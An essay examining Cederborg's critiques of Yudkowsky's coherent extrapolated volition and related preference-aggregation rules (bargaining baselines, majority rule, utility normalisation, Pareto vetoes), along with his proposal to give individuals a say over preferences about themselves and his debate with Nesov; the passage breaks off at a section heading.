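But extrapolation would have to work on almost everyone. If hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, extrapolation has to leave fewer than about 79 million people who want to create hell. Guesses on LessWrong about how many people would still want others to suffer started at around 1%, which is roughly the threshold. If hell is a million times as bad, 8,000 people are enough. They wouldn't need to be unusually sadistic, since the fanatics in the example act on a moral principle.

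Removing one kind of fanatic wouldn't solve the problem either. Cederborg argues that parliamentary CEV gives the most extra influence to whoever in the group is most determined to hurt others, whatever their reasons. He imagines two animal rights activists, Todd and Jeff. Todd wants less suffering. Jeff says he wants the same, but he really wants people to have the right morality. When he learns that many well-informed people would still choose to eat meat, he decides that they deserve punishment. The two would be almost impossible to tell apart in ordinary politics, but Jeff has far more influence than Todd in the parliament because other people's delegates will make concessions to stop him from getting what he wants.

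The concession needn't involve suffering. Cederborg also describes a man who wants everyone else punished but would accept more than his share of distant galaxies instead. The worse the punishment he has in mind, the more galaxies he gets. The people who wanted others in hell may therefore get most of the universe, even if nobody is sent there.

### What Yudkowsky conceded

In his note on Arbital, Yudkowsky says that Cederborg has given a "more-than-sufficient reason" not to use a random dictator as the negotiation baseline. He adds that anyone who can't reliably see this problem and "scream about it", possibly including himself, is "not reliably smart enough to implement CEV". He also says that humans of ordinary intelligence probably shouldn't attempt CEV anyway, even after thinking it over for a long time.

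That admission about who should build CEV gives up only one part of the design. Yudkowsky doesn't propose another baseline, or say that delegates shouldn't bargain or that CEV is the wrong goal for people wise enough to build it. The passage recommending a parliament to protect animals remains directly above his note.

Without the random dictator, though, that passage needs another reason for a majority to bargain with a minority. Some replacements would make things worse. If the baseline gave each party its worst possible result, everyone else would be bargaining to avoid a certain hell instead of a 1% chance of one. Starting from "doing nothing" would remove the threat of hell, but it raises the question of what to do about people who would rather have nothing than let heretics go unpunished.

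Cederborg thinks the trouble with the baseline results from a wider problem, which is that each person has little influence over the preferences the AI adopts about them. If the AI combines the wishes of billions of people, including a man called Steve, everyone else's wishes will outweigh Steve's in deciding which preferences about him it adopts. Cederborg argues that this is true of any *Group AI*, his term for an AI that does what a group wants, however it works out what that is. He therefore wants each person to have a say over preferences about themselves. Yudkowsky's note doesn't discuss the claim about all Group AIs, and the example of the fanatics alone doesn't prove it, because their threat depends on one particular baseline.

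Nesov defended CEV differently in his 2024 exchange with Cederborg. He treats CEV as the name for a good answer to a question that nobody can yet answer properly. He considers any written version provisional, so an AI should be careful about optimising for it and should remain open to correction. On this view, the problem of fanatics shows that parliamentary CEV is a bad attempt at describing CEV, and the designers should try again.

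Cederborg replied by describing an imaginary designer called John, who is committed to parliamentary CEV. Whenever someone shows John that it would lead to disaster, he says the extrapolation must have been done wrong, since parliamentary CEV done properly is good by definition. Cederborg thinks Nesov is making the same kind of mistake. Designers can't use a definition that excludes bad outcomes to work out which draft is safe to build, though Nesov is surely right that a flawed draft doesn't rule out a better one. According to Cederborg, Arbital's version dates from 2016, so the problem with its baseline went uncorrected there for about seven years.

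### A punishment divided into private places

Nesov's point that a single goal can vary from place to place also applies to Lesser Punishment. Cederborg told him that it contains billions of separate places, which are probably very different from one another because the AI designs each one to hurt a particular heretic. The limit on how horrific each place can get also varies, since it depends on what the heretic there can comprehend.

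The AI would need to know Ben extremely well to build his. It would have to find out what he loves and create minds that he couldn't help caring about. Nobody else's place would be quite like it, and the AI might devote an enormous amount of matter and energy to it. All of that could also be true of a private domain designed to make him happy.

The difference is whose wishes decide what happens there. Ben's delegate votes for this place only because the fanatics' wishes about Ben have made every alternative look worse. Separating him from his neighbours doesn't protect him, because the AI carries out the punishment. A boundary that kept everyone else out would also keep out anyone who came to rescue him.

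## Majority rule, summed utilities and no-one-worse-off rules

Without the threat of a lottery, hardly any delegates would vote to punish the heretics. The designers could therefore drop the lottery and let the most popular option win. They could also add up how much everybody wants each outcome, or forbid the AI to make anyone worse off. Cederborg examined all three rules in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025) and concluded that none would keep an individual safe. His case against majority rule is simple and sound. His case against adding up utilities depends on how the AI counts its options, and his case against no-one-worse-off rules on which effects count as making someone worse off.

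### A majority that hardly cares

Voting theorists often judge majority rule by the Condorcet criterion. As the mathematician Scott Garrabrant explains in *Voting Theory Introduction* (2022), it requires a voting rule to choose any option that would win a two-way majority vote against each of the others. Voting rules that meet the criterion differ only in what they do when no such option exists.

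Suppose 51% of extrapolated people agree about everything and, all else equal, would slightly prefer that the AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible. Their favourite future then includes this harm, and it beats every other future by 51 to 49, so any rule that meets the criterion must choose it. The count is the same even if each member of the majority gains 0.001 units of utility and each member of the minority loses 1,000.

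Choosing at random doesn't necessarily help. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes using a rule called maximal lotteries to train AI models on people's preferences. Under this rule, the winner can be a set of probabilities instead of a single option. But as *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) explains, an option that beats all the others one-on-one gets a probability of 1. Garrabrant has suggested a weaker criterion, under which an option must win only if it would also beat every lottery over the options. The majority's favourite must still win, because no lottery is better for the majority than getting their favourite for certain.

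Majorities in ordinary politics can rarely hurt a minority so easily. They elect people to offices with limited powers, and those people depend on courts, officials and police who may refuse to cooperate. The minority can also fight back. If you gain 0.001 units of utility from hurting them and would lose 10 in a civil war, a one in 10,000 chance of war cancels the gain. Cederborg argues that a superintelligent AI removes these obstacles and risks, so even a faint preference for hurting the minority is enough to make the majority favor it.

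But the majority has to be very united. If its members each wanted more galaxies for themselves, the 49% could offer extra galaxies to two in every 51 of them in return for peace, and the vote would go 51 to 49 the other way. So the example shows that majority rule permits the persecution, but not that it would happen often. Cederborg suggests that extrapolation could make united majorities more important, especially if many people turn out to value sharing the majority's values.

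The example is an objection to a parliament without the lottery, but not to Yudkowsky's 2004 rule, under which the strong opposition of 49% should easily counter a faint wish of 51%.

Majority rule does stop the fanatics, because they have only 1% of the vote. It would also protect Ben from billions of people who hated him, as long as more than half of humanity preferred, even slightly, to leave him alone. Without that majority he would have no protection, however much he stood to lose.

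### Bob, who wants exactly one thing

Adding up utilities takes account of how much Ben stands to lose, but it needs a common scale. If you multiply all of Anna's utilities by a thousand, they still describe the same preferences, but she counts for a thousand times as much in the sum. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020), Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord look for a scale that gives everyone an equal say. One reason to want this is to avoid a "utility monster", a person whose preferences are so strong that they outweigh everyone else's.

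They tentatively recommend giving everyone's utilities the same *variance*, which is the average squared distance from the mean. They are mainly interested in weighing moral theories within one person, but the method also works for people. According to Cederborg, if an AI used this method, the most influence would go to a man called Bob, who assigns the maximum utility to exactly one option and the minimum to every other.

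We can work out how much influence Bob gets if there are *N* options and they all count equally.

1. Bob gives his favourite 1 and everything else 0. His mean is 1/*N* and his variance is about 1/*N*, so his standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 1/√*N*.
2. To give everyone a standard deviation of 1, the AI multiplies Bob's utilities by about √*N*. The gap between his favourite and everything else is now about √*N*.
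3. An ordinary person who gives 1 to half the options and 0 to the rest has a standard deviation of ½. After scaling, that person's gap is 2.
4. Suppose *n* ordinary people all dislike Bob's option and all like some other one. Choosing Bob's costs them 2*n* in total and gains him √*N*. He outvotes them once √*N* is greater than 2*n*, or *N* is greater than 4*n*².

For eight billion people, 4*n*² is about 2.6 × 10<sup>20</sup>. That is far too many options for a human to consider, but the AI is choosing among whole futures, or among designs for a successor. One family of designs that Cederborg describes gives each person's delegate between 0 and 10<sup>20</sup> votes. Varying the votes of just two delegates produces about 10<sup>40</sup> designs.

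Bob's option is a complete description of the future, so it also determines what happens on Ben's planet. Cederborg thinks it is hard to predict what such an unusual mind would want, but it might want to hurt people.

Ordinary people may like far fewer than half of all possible futures, since most arrangements of matter contain nobody at all. If each likes only *M* futures, a tiny fraction of the total, their gaps rise to about √(*N*/*M*), and Bob outvotes *n* of them once *M* is greater than *n*², or 6.4 × 10<sup>19</sup>. Cederborg argues that an ordinary person has a large number of nearly ideal futures, because a good world stays good when small details change. If so, *M* could easily be that large.

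Bob needn't be quite so extreme. Suppose he has 68 yes-or-no requirements, such as whether a particular lamp is on, and a random future has an even chance of meeting each one. If he considers every future that misses even one equally worthless, the gap between his best and worst futures is about 17 billion, just enough to outvote everybody. If he is instead a little happier with each requirement a future meets, the gap is only about 16. In the first case, his power comes from finding 67 out of 68 no better than none. Few people are like that about anything, but one such person could outvote everybody.

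### How many options are there?

Cederborg says that Bob also wins under two other scales from the same paper. One equalises the average difference between two options (MD), and the other the average distance from the median option (MADAM). The same calculation confirms this, and Bob needs far fewer options. A simpler scale, which sets everyone's worst option to 0 and best to 1, gives Bob no advantage.

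| What the scale makes equal | Bob's gap | Gap of someone who likes half the options | Options Bob needs to outvote 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | √*N* | 2 | 2.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> |
| Average difference between options (MD) | *N*/2 | 2 | 3.2 × 10<sup>10</sup> |
| Average distance from the median (MADAM) | *N* | 2 | 1.6 × 10<sup>10</sup> |
| Worst and best (zero-to-one) | 1 | 1 | Never enough |

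Except under zero-to-one scaling, Bob's power comes from the number of options he dislikes, so it matters what counts as a separate option. Stuart Armstrong shows in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* (2018) that adding or removing exact duplicates of an option changes the variance scale. He worries that the result could depend on irrelevant details, such as whether the light from a distant star is slightly redder than expected.

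Merging duplicates can remove all of Bob's extra influence. Suppose everyone else sorts futures only into good and bad, and considers Bob's favourite bad. If the AI merges futures that nobody tells apart, three remain: a good one, a bad one and Bob's. Each person, including Bob, likes only one of the three, so each has a gap of about 2.1 between the future they like and the other two, and any two other people can outvote Bob. But real people usually have at least slight preferences between similar futures, so with eight billion people there would probably be few exact duplicates to merge.

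The AI could also give some options more weight than others. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord propose weighting each option by its prior credence, roughly how probable it seemed before any evidence came in. If Bob's favourite has a weight of one in a thousand, his gap is about 32 and seventeen ordinary people can outvote him. If its weight is below about 4 × 10<sup>−21</sup>, even eight billion people can't outvote him. An exactly specified future would presumably have a tiny weight. People also have different priors, so the designers would have to choose one for everybody, and that choice would partly determine how much say Bob gets.

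Another approach is to give the AI a short menu and rescale everyone's utilities for that menu alone. With 100 options, Bob's gap is about 10, so six ordinary people can outvote him. The paper rejects this partly because it can produce cycles, choosing A over B, B over C and C over A as the menu changes. Whoever wrote the menu would also have a lot of power.

Zero-to-one scaling avoids these problems with counting, and Armstrong finds that it has the best formal properties of the methods he compares. But it favours people with all-or-nothing preferences. Suppose Ben rates heaven at 1 and hell at −100, and losing his lamps would lower his utility by 1. After scaling, that loss is only about 0.01. If Anna cares only that his lamps are off, she loses a full 1 when they are on, and she outweighs a hundred people like Ben. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reject this scale for a similar reason.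 In their example, Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism and gives 1% to a theory that absolutely forbids lying. Under zero-to-one scaling, she should not lie to a murderer at the door, even to save her family.

Ben isn't safe even if there are no Bobs and Anna is less single-minded. Under variance scaling, if Ben is the ordinary person in the example, losing his lamps lowers his utility by at most 2 units. The gains of eight billion other people outweigh that loss if they average more than a quarter of a billionth of a unit.

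### Giving everyone a veto

Under a rule against making anyone worse off, no number of small gains can make up for Ben's loss. David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who writes as davidad, suggested something like this rule in *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (2023). He wrote that plans for using powerful AI to get through the most dangerous period should be as close as possible to fair Pareto improvements for all citizens. A Pareto improvement makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off.

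The list calls for choosing a plan by bargaining from a random-dictator baseline, so Cederborg raised the problem of the fanatics. davidad replied that the dictator could choose only among Pareto improvements on a world without superintelligence. Torturing heretics would leave them worse off than in that world, so even a fanatical dictator couldn't choose it.

That protects Ben, but how much depends on the baseline. In the earlier case, dividing the world gives Anna 4 units and Ben 10, while a common lighting rule gives them 6 each. Suppose that without a superintelligence they would have 3 each.

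| Baseline | Does a division pass? | Does the common rule pass? |
|---|---|---|
| No superintelligence (Anna 3, Ben 3) | Yes | Yes |
| Division already in place (Anna 4, Ben 10) | It is the baseline | No, Ben loses 4 |
| Common rule already in place (Anna 6, Ben 6) | No, Anna loses 2 | It is the baseline |

With davidad's baseline, the AI could impose the common rule and Ben could not veto it, because he would still be better off than in a world without superintelligence. The veto guarantees him only what he would have had in that world. If that world is heading for a disaster, the AI could treat him in almost any way short of the disaster without giving him a veto.

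### Does anything pass?

Cederborg raises the more basic objection that, among billions of people, every possible action by a powerful AI makes things worse for somebody, and so does inaction. If so, there are no Pareto improvements for the delegates to vote on.

One reader answered him with cake. Nine heretics and a fanatic have one cake each, and a machine can make twenty more. The fanatic loses a unit of utility for each cake that a heretic gets, but gains one for each of his own. If the machine gives him eleven and each heretic one, he gains 11 − 9 = 2 and each heretic gains 1, so everyone is better off. (His hostility still pays, since he is a tenth of the group and gets more than half the cake.)

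The objection therefore needs someone whose agreement no compensation could win. Cederborg describes such a man, who thinks a powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics, and that a world whose fate rests with an AI that neglects this duty is worse than a world with no AI. If he and a heretic who refuses to be punished both keep their views after extrapolation, they will between them veto every AI, because any AI will either spare the heretic or punish him.

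The reader suggested that the delegates could create an AI that was unable to punish anyone and so had no duty to. Cederborg replied that creating such an AI would itself let heretics escape punishment. The reader put the chance that people like this leave no Pareto improvements at about 20%, while Cederborg thinks it is certain in a population of billions. His argument needs only one person with a fairly simple moral conviction, so 20% seems low, but his certainty rests on an untested claim about what extrapolation does to real people.

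Cederborg's claim about inaction applies only once someone has built an AI that could punish heretics. If that AI does nothing, the fanatic has exactly what he objected to. But if nobody builds it, everyone stays at davidad's baseline, so nobody can be worse off than the baseline. A project that found no Pareto improvements could therefore still stop, which would be frustrating but much better than the fanatics' punishments. Finding none would be more dangerous if the designers had already switched on an AI that blocked everything except Pareto improvements.

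The list also includes the wording "as close as possible to" a Pareto improvement, which is looser than the rule Cederborg attacks. This means the AI can always choose some plan, but it needs a way to measure closeness. If it counts the people who end up worse off, ruining Ben's life is no worse than offending one fanatic. If it adds up their losses, it again needs a common scale for utilities, and the problem with Bob may return. It helps somewhat that the list includes well-being, as well as people's own standards, as a basis for judging plans. A fanatic who is outraged but otherwise flourishing might not count as worse off in terms of well-being.

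### Counting only what happens in your own domain

A narrower veto would count a person as worse off only if her own domain gets worse by her own standards. To apply it to Anna's utility *u*(*x*, *y*), the AI looks at the change in *x*, her domain, and holds *y*, everyone else's, at the baseline. Anna can still veto floodlights over her own planet, but not Ben's lamps. The fanatic can't veto the heretics' freedom, because they live somewhere else.

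Cederborg's objection then loses most of its force. If the AI offers everyone more energy to use at home and leaves alone anyone who doesn't want it, somebody is better off and nobody's domain is worse. The fanatic could insist that living under an unethical AI ruins his own life, wherever the heretics live, but the designers could decide not to count this as an effect on his domain.

The narrower veto also blocks some changes that everyone wants, as we would expect from Sen's theorem. If Anna and Ben both want to swap skies even though each would get a worse one at home, the swap fails unless the AI lets them waive their vetoes.

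It also works only once somebody has drawn the domains. One item on the list is that plans should respect "the natural boundaries of humans", which would protect bodies and perhaps homes. But the AI could give every unclaimed galaxy to Anna without breaking the rule, because Ben's body and house would be untouched. To give Ben a planet, somebody has to divide up territory that nobody owns in the baseline.

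A majority could draw the map of domains so that the other 49% got nothing. Adding up utilities could let Bob draw it. If everyone had to agree, the fanatic would refuse any map that gave heretics somewhere safe to live. His refusal would count because no domains would exist yet to exclude his preferences about other people's lives.

That leaves the designers, but Yudkowsky wanted humanity to make this kind of decision. The designers might start by giving each person their own body, their home and an equal share of unclaimed space. They would still have to decide whether the light from Ben's lamps stops being his when it reaches Anna's planet.

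## A say over the preferences that concern oneself

Cederborg's remedy applies before anyone assigns private domains. The AI has to collect people's wishes before it can decide anything, and some of those wishes are about Ben. Cederborg would give Ben a say over which wishes about him the AI adopts.

*A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* states the rule for an ordinary man called Steve. If a preference is about Steve, the AI takes it into account only if at least one of two conditions holds:

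- The preference counts as concern for Steve's well-being.
- Steve would approve of the AI taking it into account.

The same rule protects everyone whose wishes the AI extrapolates, not just Steve. Cederborg adds it to parliamentary CEV and calls the result MPCEV, where the M stands for "modified". He offers it as one of a large family of possible designs and doesn't define its terms precisely.

### What happens to the fanatics

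The fanatics had power because the heretics feared that a lottery might send them to hell. Under the modified rule, the fanatics' delegates can't vote for hell, because the wish to punish heretics is about the heretics, isn't concern for their well-being, and doesn't have their approval. A fanatic's delegate can still vote for whatever the fanatic wants for himself.

In Yudkowsky's example, where heaven is worth 1 and getting nothing is worth 0, a hostile 1% left everyone else with an expected value of −0.01 if there was no deal. Suppose a fanatic who became dictator could now do nothing worse than take all the resources for himself. The others' expected value would then be 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99, so they would give up about 1% of the future to avoid the lottery, the same share that any other 1% of humanity could ask for. Making hell a million times worse would not change this, because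 the fanatic could not impose it.

The rule also deals with a variant that Cederborg described to a reader, in which the fanatics offer to spare mild heretics who convert but still want to hurt the severe ones who refuse. The mild heretics vote for this because nothing else is sure to save them. Under the rule, nobody can threaten the mild heretics, and a wish to hurt the severe ones doesn't count.

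However, the rule restricts the AI's reasons for acting, not the effects of its actions. Suppose a dictator wants to turn all the matter in the solar system into a cathedral. His wish isn't about Ben, so the rule gives Ben no say over it, even though carrying it out would use the matter in Ben's body. Cederborg says that influence over the preferences that concern oneself is necessary for safety but far from sufficient.

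### Why not just filter out cruelty?

A reader commenting on *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* also proposed that people could ask the AI to delete all knowledge of them from other people's minds, and that no outcome should include anyone who doesn't consent to being there. Cederborg agreed that this would prevent some bad outcomes, but replied that the fanatics want every heretic punished and would still want this after forgetting all their names.

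Another reader, commenting on *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, suggested removing any preference that other people's preferences be frustrated. People could still want a man to stop cracking his knuckles, but they couldn't want him to suffer. This is close to Harsanyi's exclusion of malice.

Cederborg answered with the example of a man called George, who thinks it would be sort of nice if the AI put all heretics in whatever situation would make George feel the most regret. George's wish is expressed only in terms of his own feelings, so a filter for wishes to make others suffer could miss it. Even a faint wish of this kind would give him bargaining power. Cederborg thinks people's reasons for wanting terrible things to happen to others are too many and varied to list. His own rule doesn't need such a list, because it depends on whom a wish is about.

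It can be hard to tell whether a preference concerns a particular person. Cederborg points out that the reader's filter would miss the fanatic who objects to any AI that neglects its duty to punish heretics. The fanatic is also a problem for Cederborg's own rule. Taken literally, the fanatic's demand that "the AI must be ethical" is a wish about the AI, so Steve would have no say over it.

Cederborg says the rule works on essentially any common-sense reading of its terms. On such a reading, the fanatic's wish is presumably about Steve, because Steve's punishment is what would satisfy it. But if a wish is about a person whenever its satisfaction depends on what happens to them, many harmless wishes are about other people. If Anna and Ben meet in a chess final, for example, Anna's wish to win is also a wish for Ben to lose.

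### Crossing out wishes

People with control over outcomes can easily conflict, as Prude and Lewd did. In a comment on *A list of core AI safety problems*, Cederborg argues that his rule introduces no contradictions, because people's influence applies in "AI preference adoption space", not to outcomes. He doesn't explain this further, but another of his examples helps clarify it.

Builders in ancient Egypt used the stones of a Middle Kingdom temple to build a New Kingdom one, which was later destroyed too. Intef believes that anyone who can rebuild the older temple from those stones must do so. Ahmose believes the same about the newer temple. Neither of them hates anyone, and hardly anybody else would mind either choice. But there is only one set of stones, so if each man can veto any future in which an AI fails to rebuild his temple, the AI has no permissible way to act.

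Crossing wishes off a list can't lead to this kind of deadlock, because if Steve crosses off one wish and Ben crosses off another, the AI is left with a shorter list. A wish for Steve and Ben to marry each other is about both of them, so it stays only if both approve. The AI then combines the remaining wishes by bargaining or some other method. Intef's and Ahmose's wishes are about stones, so both stay on the list, and one of them loses when the AI combines the wishes.

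This doesn't guarantee anyone a particular outcome, and it can rule out an outcome everyone prefers. Prude would cross out Lewd's wish that Prude read the book, and Lewd would cross out Prude's wish that Lewd not read it. Lewd then reads it, although both would rather Prude did. Here, the person whom a meddlesome wish concerns decides whether to exclude it, whereas in Sen's solution people choose not to have their own meddlesome wishes counted.

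Prude and Lewd might want a deal in which each approves of the other's wish. But if approvals can depend on each other, contradictions can return. Suppose Anna approves of Ben's wishes about her if and only if he approves of hers about him, while Ben approves if and only if she doesn't. No combination of answers meets both conditions. The designers could avoid this by asking everyone separately and treating a conditional yes as a no, but that would also prevent Prude and Lewd from making their deal.

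### Testing the rule

Cederborg admits that this kind of influence is "very underspecified" and that designers will have to classify many borderline cases arbitrarily. In his post, he doesn't test the rule on cases like the following four, so the objections based on them are inferences from the rule's wording.

A fanatic sincerely believes that pain in this life will save Steve from much worse pain in the next, and wants the AI to inflict that pain. This is concern for Steve's well-being, so it seems to count even if Steve objects. Extrapolation could correct any factual mistake, and a fanatic who learned that there was no next life would presumably drop the plan. But another fanatic might think that a purified life is better however much it hurts, and no fact would refute that view.

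The designers could define Steve's well-being by his own extrapolated view. This would protect him from both fanatics, and it would protect Ben if Anna decided that a dark sky would be good for him. But the first condition would then add little to the second, at least for adults, because Steve would usually approve of wishes that were good for him by his own standards.

Anna wants everyone, including Ben, to live under a dark sky. If Ben's refusal removed her whole wish, any one person could block almost any wish about society. It would be better to remove only the part about Ben. This would also work for the fanatics' wish to punish all heretics, since each heretic would remove himself from it, leaving no one to punish.

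Some wishes are harder to divide by person. If Anna wants nobody to own more than twice as much as anyone else, and Ben is by far the richest person, her wish has little point if it leaves him out. In a later comment, Cederborg suggests giving Steve a say over demands that refer *only* to him. That would keep Anna's wish intact, but a fanatic could get around Steve's refusal by making a demand about Steve and one other heretic.

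Steve has attacked Anna and would do it again. The AI ignores her wish for it to restrain him, because that wish is about Steve, isn't for his benefit and doesn't have his approval. But her wish not to be attacked is about herself, and the AI could restrain Steve to grant it.

We can tell these two wishes apart by holding fixed everything that happens to Anna and asking whether she still cares what happens to Steve. If she only wants to be safe, she doesn't. If she wants him in prison even after he has stopped being dangerous, she does, and the AI ignores that wish, which some people would call merciful and others unjust. By the same test, Anna's wish to win at chess is about herself, while her objection to lamps she will never see is about Ben, or perhaps his children.

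A baby can't approve of anything, but its parents' hope that it will grow up healthy counts as concern for its well-being, so the first condition is essential for children. The parents' hope that it will become a cellist may have to qualify under the second condition, which asks whether the child *would* approve. The child might approve if it grew up surrounded by cellos but not if it were brought up differently, so the answer could depend on whether the AI had already granted the parents' wish.

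The first condition also brings back the conflict over the sky. Anna wants Ben's children to see the stars because she thinks it would be good for them. Her wish therefore counts without Ben's approval, as do similar wishes from billions of other people. Ben's own wish for his children counts too, but the other wishes may outweigh it. The rule may protect Ben from wishes about himself, but it won't necessarily let him decide how other people in his domain live.

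### Dave and his knuckles

Cederborg argues that no Group AI can give everyone this kind of influence. He says that an AI design has the SPADI feature (Self Preference Adoption Decision Influence) if it gives each person "meaningful influence" over whether the AI adopts preferences that refer to her. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* tries to prove that SPADI is incompatible with being a Group AI, using a man called Dave who cracks his knuckles. The argument goes like this:

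1. A Group AI does what the group wants.
2. Dave wants to go on being someone who likes to crack his knuckles, and everyone else wants him to stop being that kind of person. They all agree that the will of the group is to put a stop to it.
3. So any Group AI would change Dave.
4. Changing Dave isn't a means to anything else. An AI would do it only because it had adopted a preference about Dave that he had no control over.
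5. So an AI with the SPADI feature would leave him alone.
6. No AI can do both, so no Group AI has the SPADI feature.

Cederborg rules out some complications. The AI can change Dave without any relevant side effects. Everyone feels equally strongly, and they agree about everything else, including how much each person should own. Nobody would regard the change as a violation of Dave's rights, and nobody has any view about individual autonomy or about whether an AI should do what the group wants.

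A Group AI might leave Dave alone if enough people thought strongly enough that his knuckles are his own business. Many real people do think so, which may make the assumption about autonomy seem unfair. Cederborg replies that different designs can sometimes do the same thing. If everyone cared only about cheesecake, a Group AI would maximise cheesecake, but it would still be a different design from an AI built to maximise cheesecake whatever people wanted.

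This seems right, because a design has to determine what the AI does for any group of people, so one group is enough to show that two kinds of design are incompatible. Sen's theorem similarly assumes that a rule must handle any preferences. But the argument shows only that a Group AI can't guarantee to leave Dave alone. It leaves open whether an AI that followed the volition of actual humanity would change him.

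The fifth step is weaker, because people can have influence and still lose. Suppose an AI gave Dave's wishes about himself a billion times the weight of anyone else's. Eight billion people who disagreed just as strongly would still outweigh him by eight to one. He would need something closer to a veto to be sure that the AI would leave him alone.

MPCEV doesn't always give Dave a say over the preferences that concern him. Suppose everyone else wants to change him because they think he would be happier. Their wishes count because they come from concern for his well-being, so the delegates can vote to change him. Cederborg describes MPCEV as roughly parliamentary CEV with the SPADI feature added, but by the standard in his own argument, it seems to lack that feature in this case. He could drop the first condition, but that would cause trouble for babies. Or he could accept a weaker kind of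 influence, but then Dave's case alone wouldn't prove that such influence was incompatible with a Group AI.

People can also disagree about what counts as doing what a group wants. Under MPCEV, billions of delegates still bargain over everything except the wishes that the rule excludes. We usually call a country a democracy even if its constitution puts some matters beyond a vote, and someone could describe MPCEV as following humanity's will in the same limited sense. Cederborg says MPCEV is no longer a Group AI, and therefore not a version of CEV. He accepts that some cases of both Group AIs and SPADI are unclear, but thinks Dave's case is clear.

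### Gregg and his cells

The incompatibility matters only if people's safety depends on this influence. Cederborg argues that it does, because a clever AI that wanted to hurt Steve could find ways around its constraints. What the AI wants for Steve is therefore crucial, and in a group of billions he would have almost no influence over what it wants. Cederborg concludes that Steve has no reason to expect a Group AI to want to help him rather than hurt him.

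Cederborg compares a group and its members to a person and his cells. Suppose Gregg wants to upload his mind to a computer and would prefer that none of his cells survive afterwards. An AI that did what Gregg wanted would kill them all. This wouldn't show that it had extrapolated Gregg badly, because Gregg and his cells are different kinds of things, and what is good for one may be bad for the other. Likewise, he thinks an AI could extrapolate a group correctly and still harm the people in it.

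He adds that a group's will is harder to identify than a person's. Even without any extrapolation, Gregg wants things and can object to what you do next, whereas eight billion people disagree, including about how to settle disagreements. To get a single will from them, you have to choose a method for combining theirs, and different methods may give control to a narrow majority, to fanatics, or to Bob, who wants only one thing. There is no separate "humanity" that could complain that the method had misrepresented it.

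This is a good reason not to assume that a wiser or better-informed AI would notice that it was serving the wrong group will. But the comparison with cells is misleading in one respect, because Steve's wishes contribute to humanity's volition, while Gregg's cells have no wishes that contribute to his. Nearly everyone wants not to be tortured, and many people want the same for strangers. A method for combining wishes would usually have to take some account of that. So Steve has some reason to expect help, though it may not be nearly enough if most people dislike him or the method gives extra power to those who want to hurt him.

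### What counts as CEV?

Cederborg's exchange with Nesov began in the comments on *Managing risks while trying to do good*. Nesov had written that the practical near-term solution was to avoid optimising too hard and to build an archipelago, with membranes between people and between communities. Nesov's long-term ideal was "something like CEV". Cederborg asked whether this would include MPCEV. If so, he thought it might be a good long-term solution, though he didn't see how anyone could be certain.

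Nesov first replied that humanity's volition might draw boundaries between people. This answers the claim that a Group AI must treat everyone badly, but not the argument about Dave, because in that example nobody wants a boundary around his knuckles.

His other reply was that any written version of CEV is provisional and needs continual correction. It is only a *proxy*, a stand-in that resembles the real objective, and optimising hard for a proxy tends to produce outcomes where it differs most from what you wanted (a problem known as Goodhart's law). He thought Cederborg was putting a lot of effort into finding flaws in particular proxies, when nobody should optimise strongly for a proxy in which people can find such flaws, and that a better description wouldn't fix this problem.

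Cederborg objected that Nesov protects CEV from criticism by treating any version that isn't worth aiming at as badly constructed. He compared this with a project to build an AI that reduces suffering. Such an AI would tend to kill everyone, since dead people don't suffer. The man running the project could blame each disaster on a faulty definition of suffering, go back to improve it, and never discover that the goal itself was the problem.

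Part of this dispute is about a word.

| What "CEV" means | Could it be wrong to aim at CEV? | Is MPCEV a version of CEV? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI that does what humanity would want after extrapolation | Yes | Not according to Cederborg |
| Whatever turns out to be right to aim at | No, by definition | Yes, if it turns out to be right |

Cederborg uses the first meaning, and Nesov is closer to the second. Cederborg noticed the difference and offered to rephrase his claim. If "CEV" is just a label for the right answer, he said, then the coherent extrapolated volition of humanity doesn't deserve the label. This is consistent, though it sounds odd. The second meaning can't give anyone a reason to prefer humanity's volition to some other goal, because it leaves the goal unspecified.

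### Building the protection in

They also disagree about whether the designers should build Steve's protection into the initial dynamic or leave it to emerge later, which no definition can settle. Cederborg wants it there from the start, because the designers can't foresee everything their design implies and he doesn't think they should count on catching a mistake afterwards. They could add a Last Judge or design the AI to accept correction, but either safeguard might fail. They could also add the same safeguards to MPCEV, so the safeguards aren't a reason to choose a goal that doesn't protect individuals.

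Cederborg also doesn't think it would be safe to let one person's extrapolated self choose how to combine everyone's wishes. If that person chose parliamentary CEV, which includes fanatics, they would have no technical error to discover. Being cleverer helps you solve a problem that has a correct answer, but Cederborg denies that "what does humanity want?" has a correct answer until somebody has chosen a method for combining wishes.

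Nesov's continual correction faces a similar difficulty, because whoever corrects the proxy needs a standard for recognising mistakes. If the standard is what humanity as a whole wants, a persecuted minority could remain unprotected after any number of corrections. If the standard is that the group should not make anyone suffer, the designers have already built in something like Cederborg's protection.

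But Nesov's warning applies to MPCEV as well. An AI that pursued the written rule as hard as possible could let in the preferences of the fanatic who wants to save Steve's soul. Cederborg says his main worry is a future proposal that includes every feature then known to be necessary, including this protection for individuals, and still leads to disaster because of a mistake nobody has noticed. So he and Nesov both expect that any rule people write down now will need correcting. Their approaches are compatible, since designers could build in a protection for individuals and also allow for its revision.

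They would then have to decide who may lift the shield, as with a temporary one. Cederborg's second condition offers an answer for adults, because Steve can approve of other people's wishes about him without exposing anyone else. Ben could likewise let Anna's opinion of his lamps count, or refuse. But he has that choice only if the AI treats her wish as about him. If the designers have decided it is about his children or the sky, the AI won't ask him.

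## A separate world for each person

Nobody would have to decide whether the sky belongs to Ben if he had one that nobody else could see. Two proposals give every person a world of her own, probably a simulated one, run by an AI that serves only her. The AIs then don't need to combine Anna's wishes about skies with Ben's. But both worlds still run on physical machines, and something has to stop Anna's AI from interfering with Ben's world.

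### Yampolskiy's simulated universes

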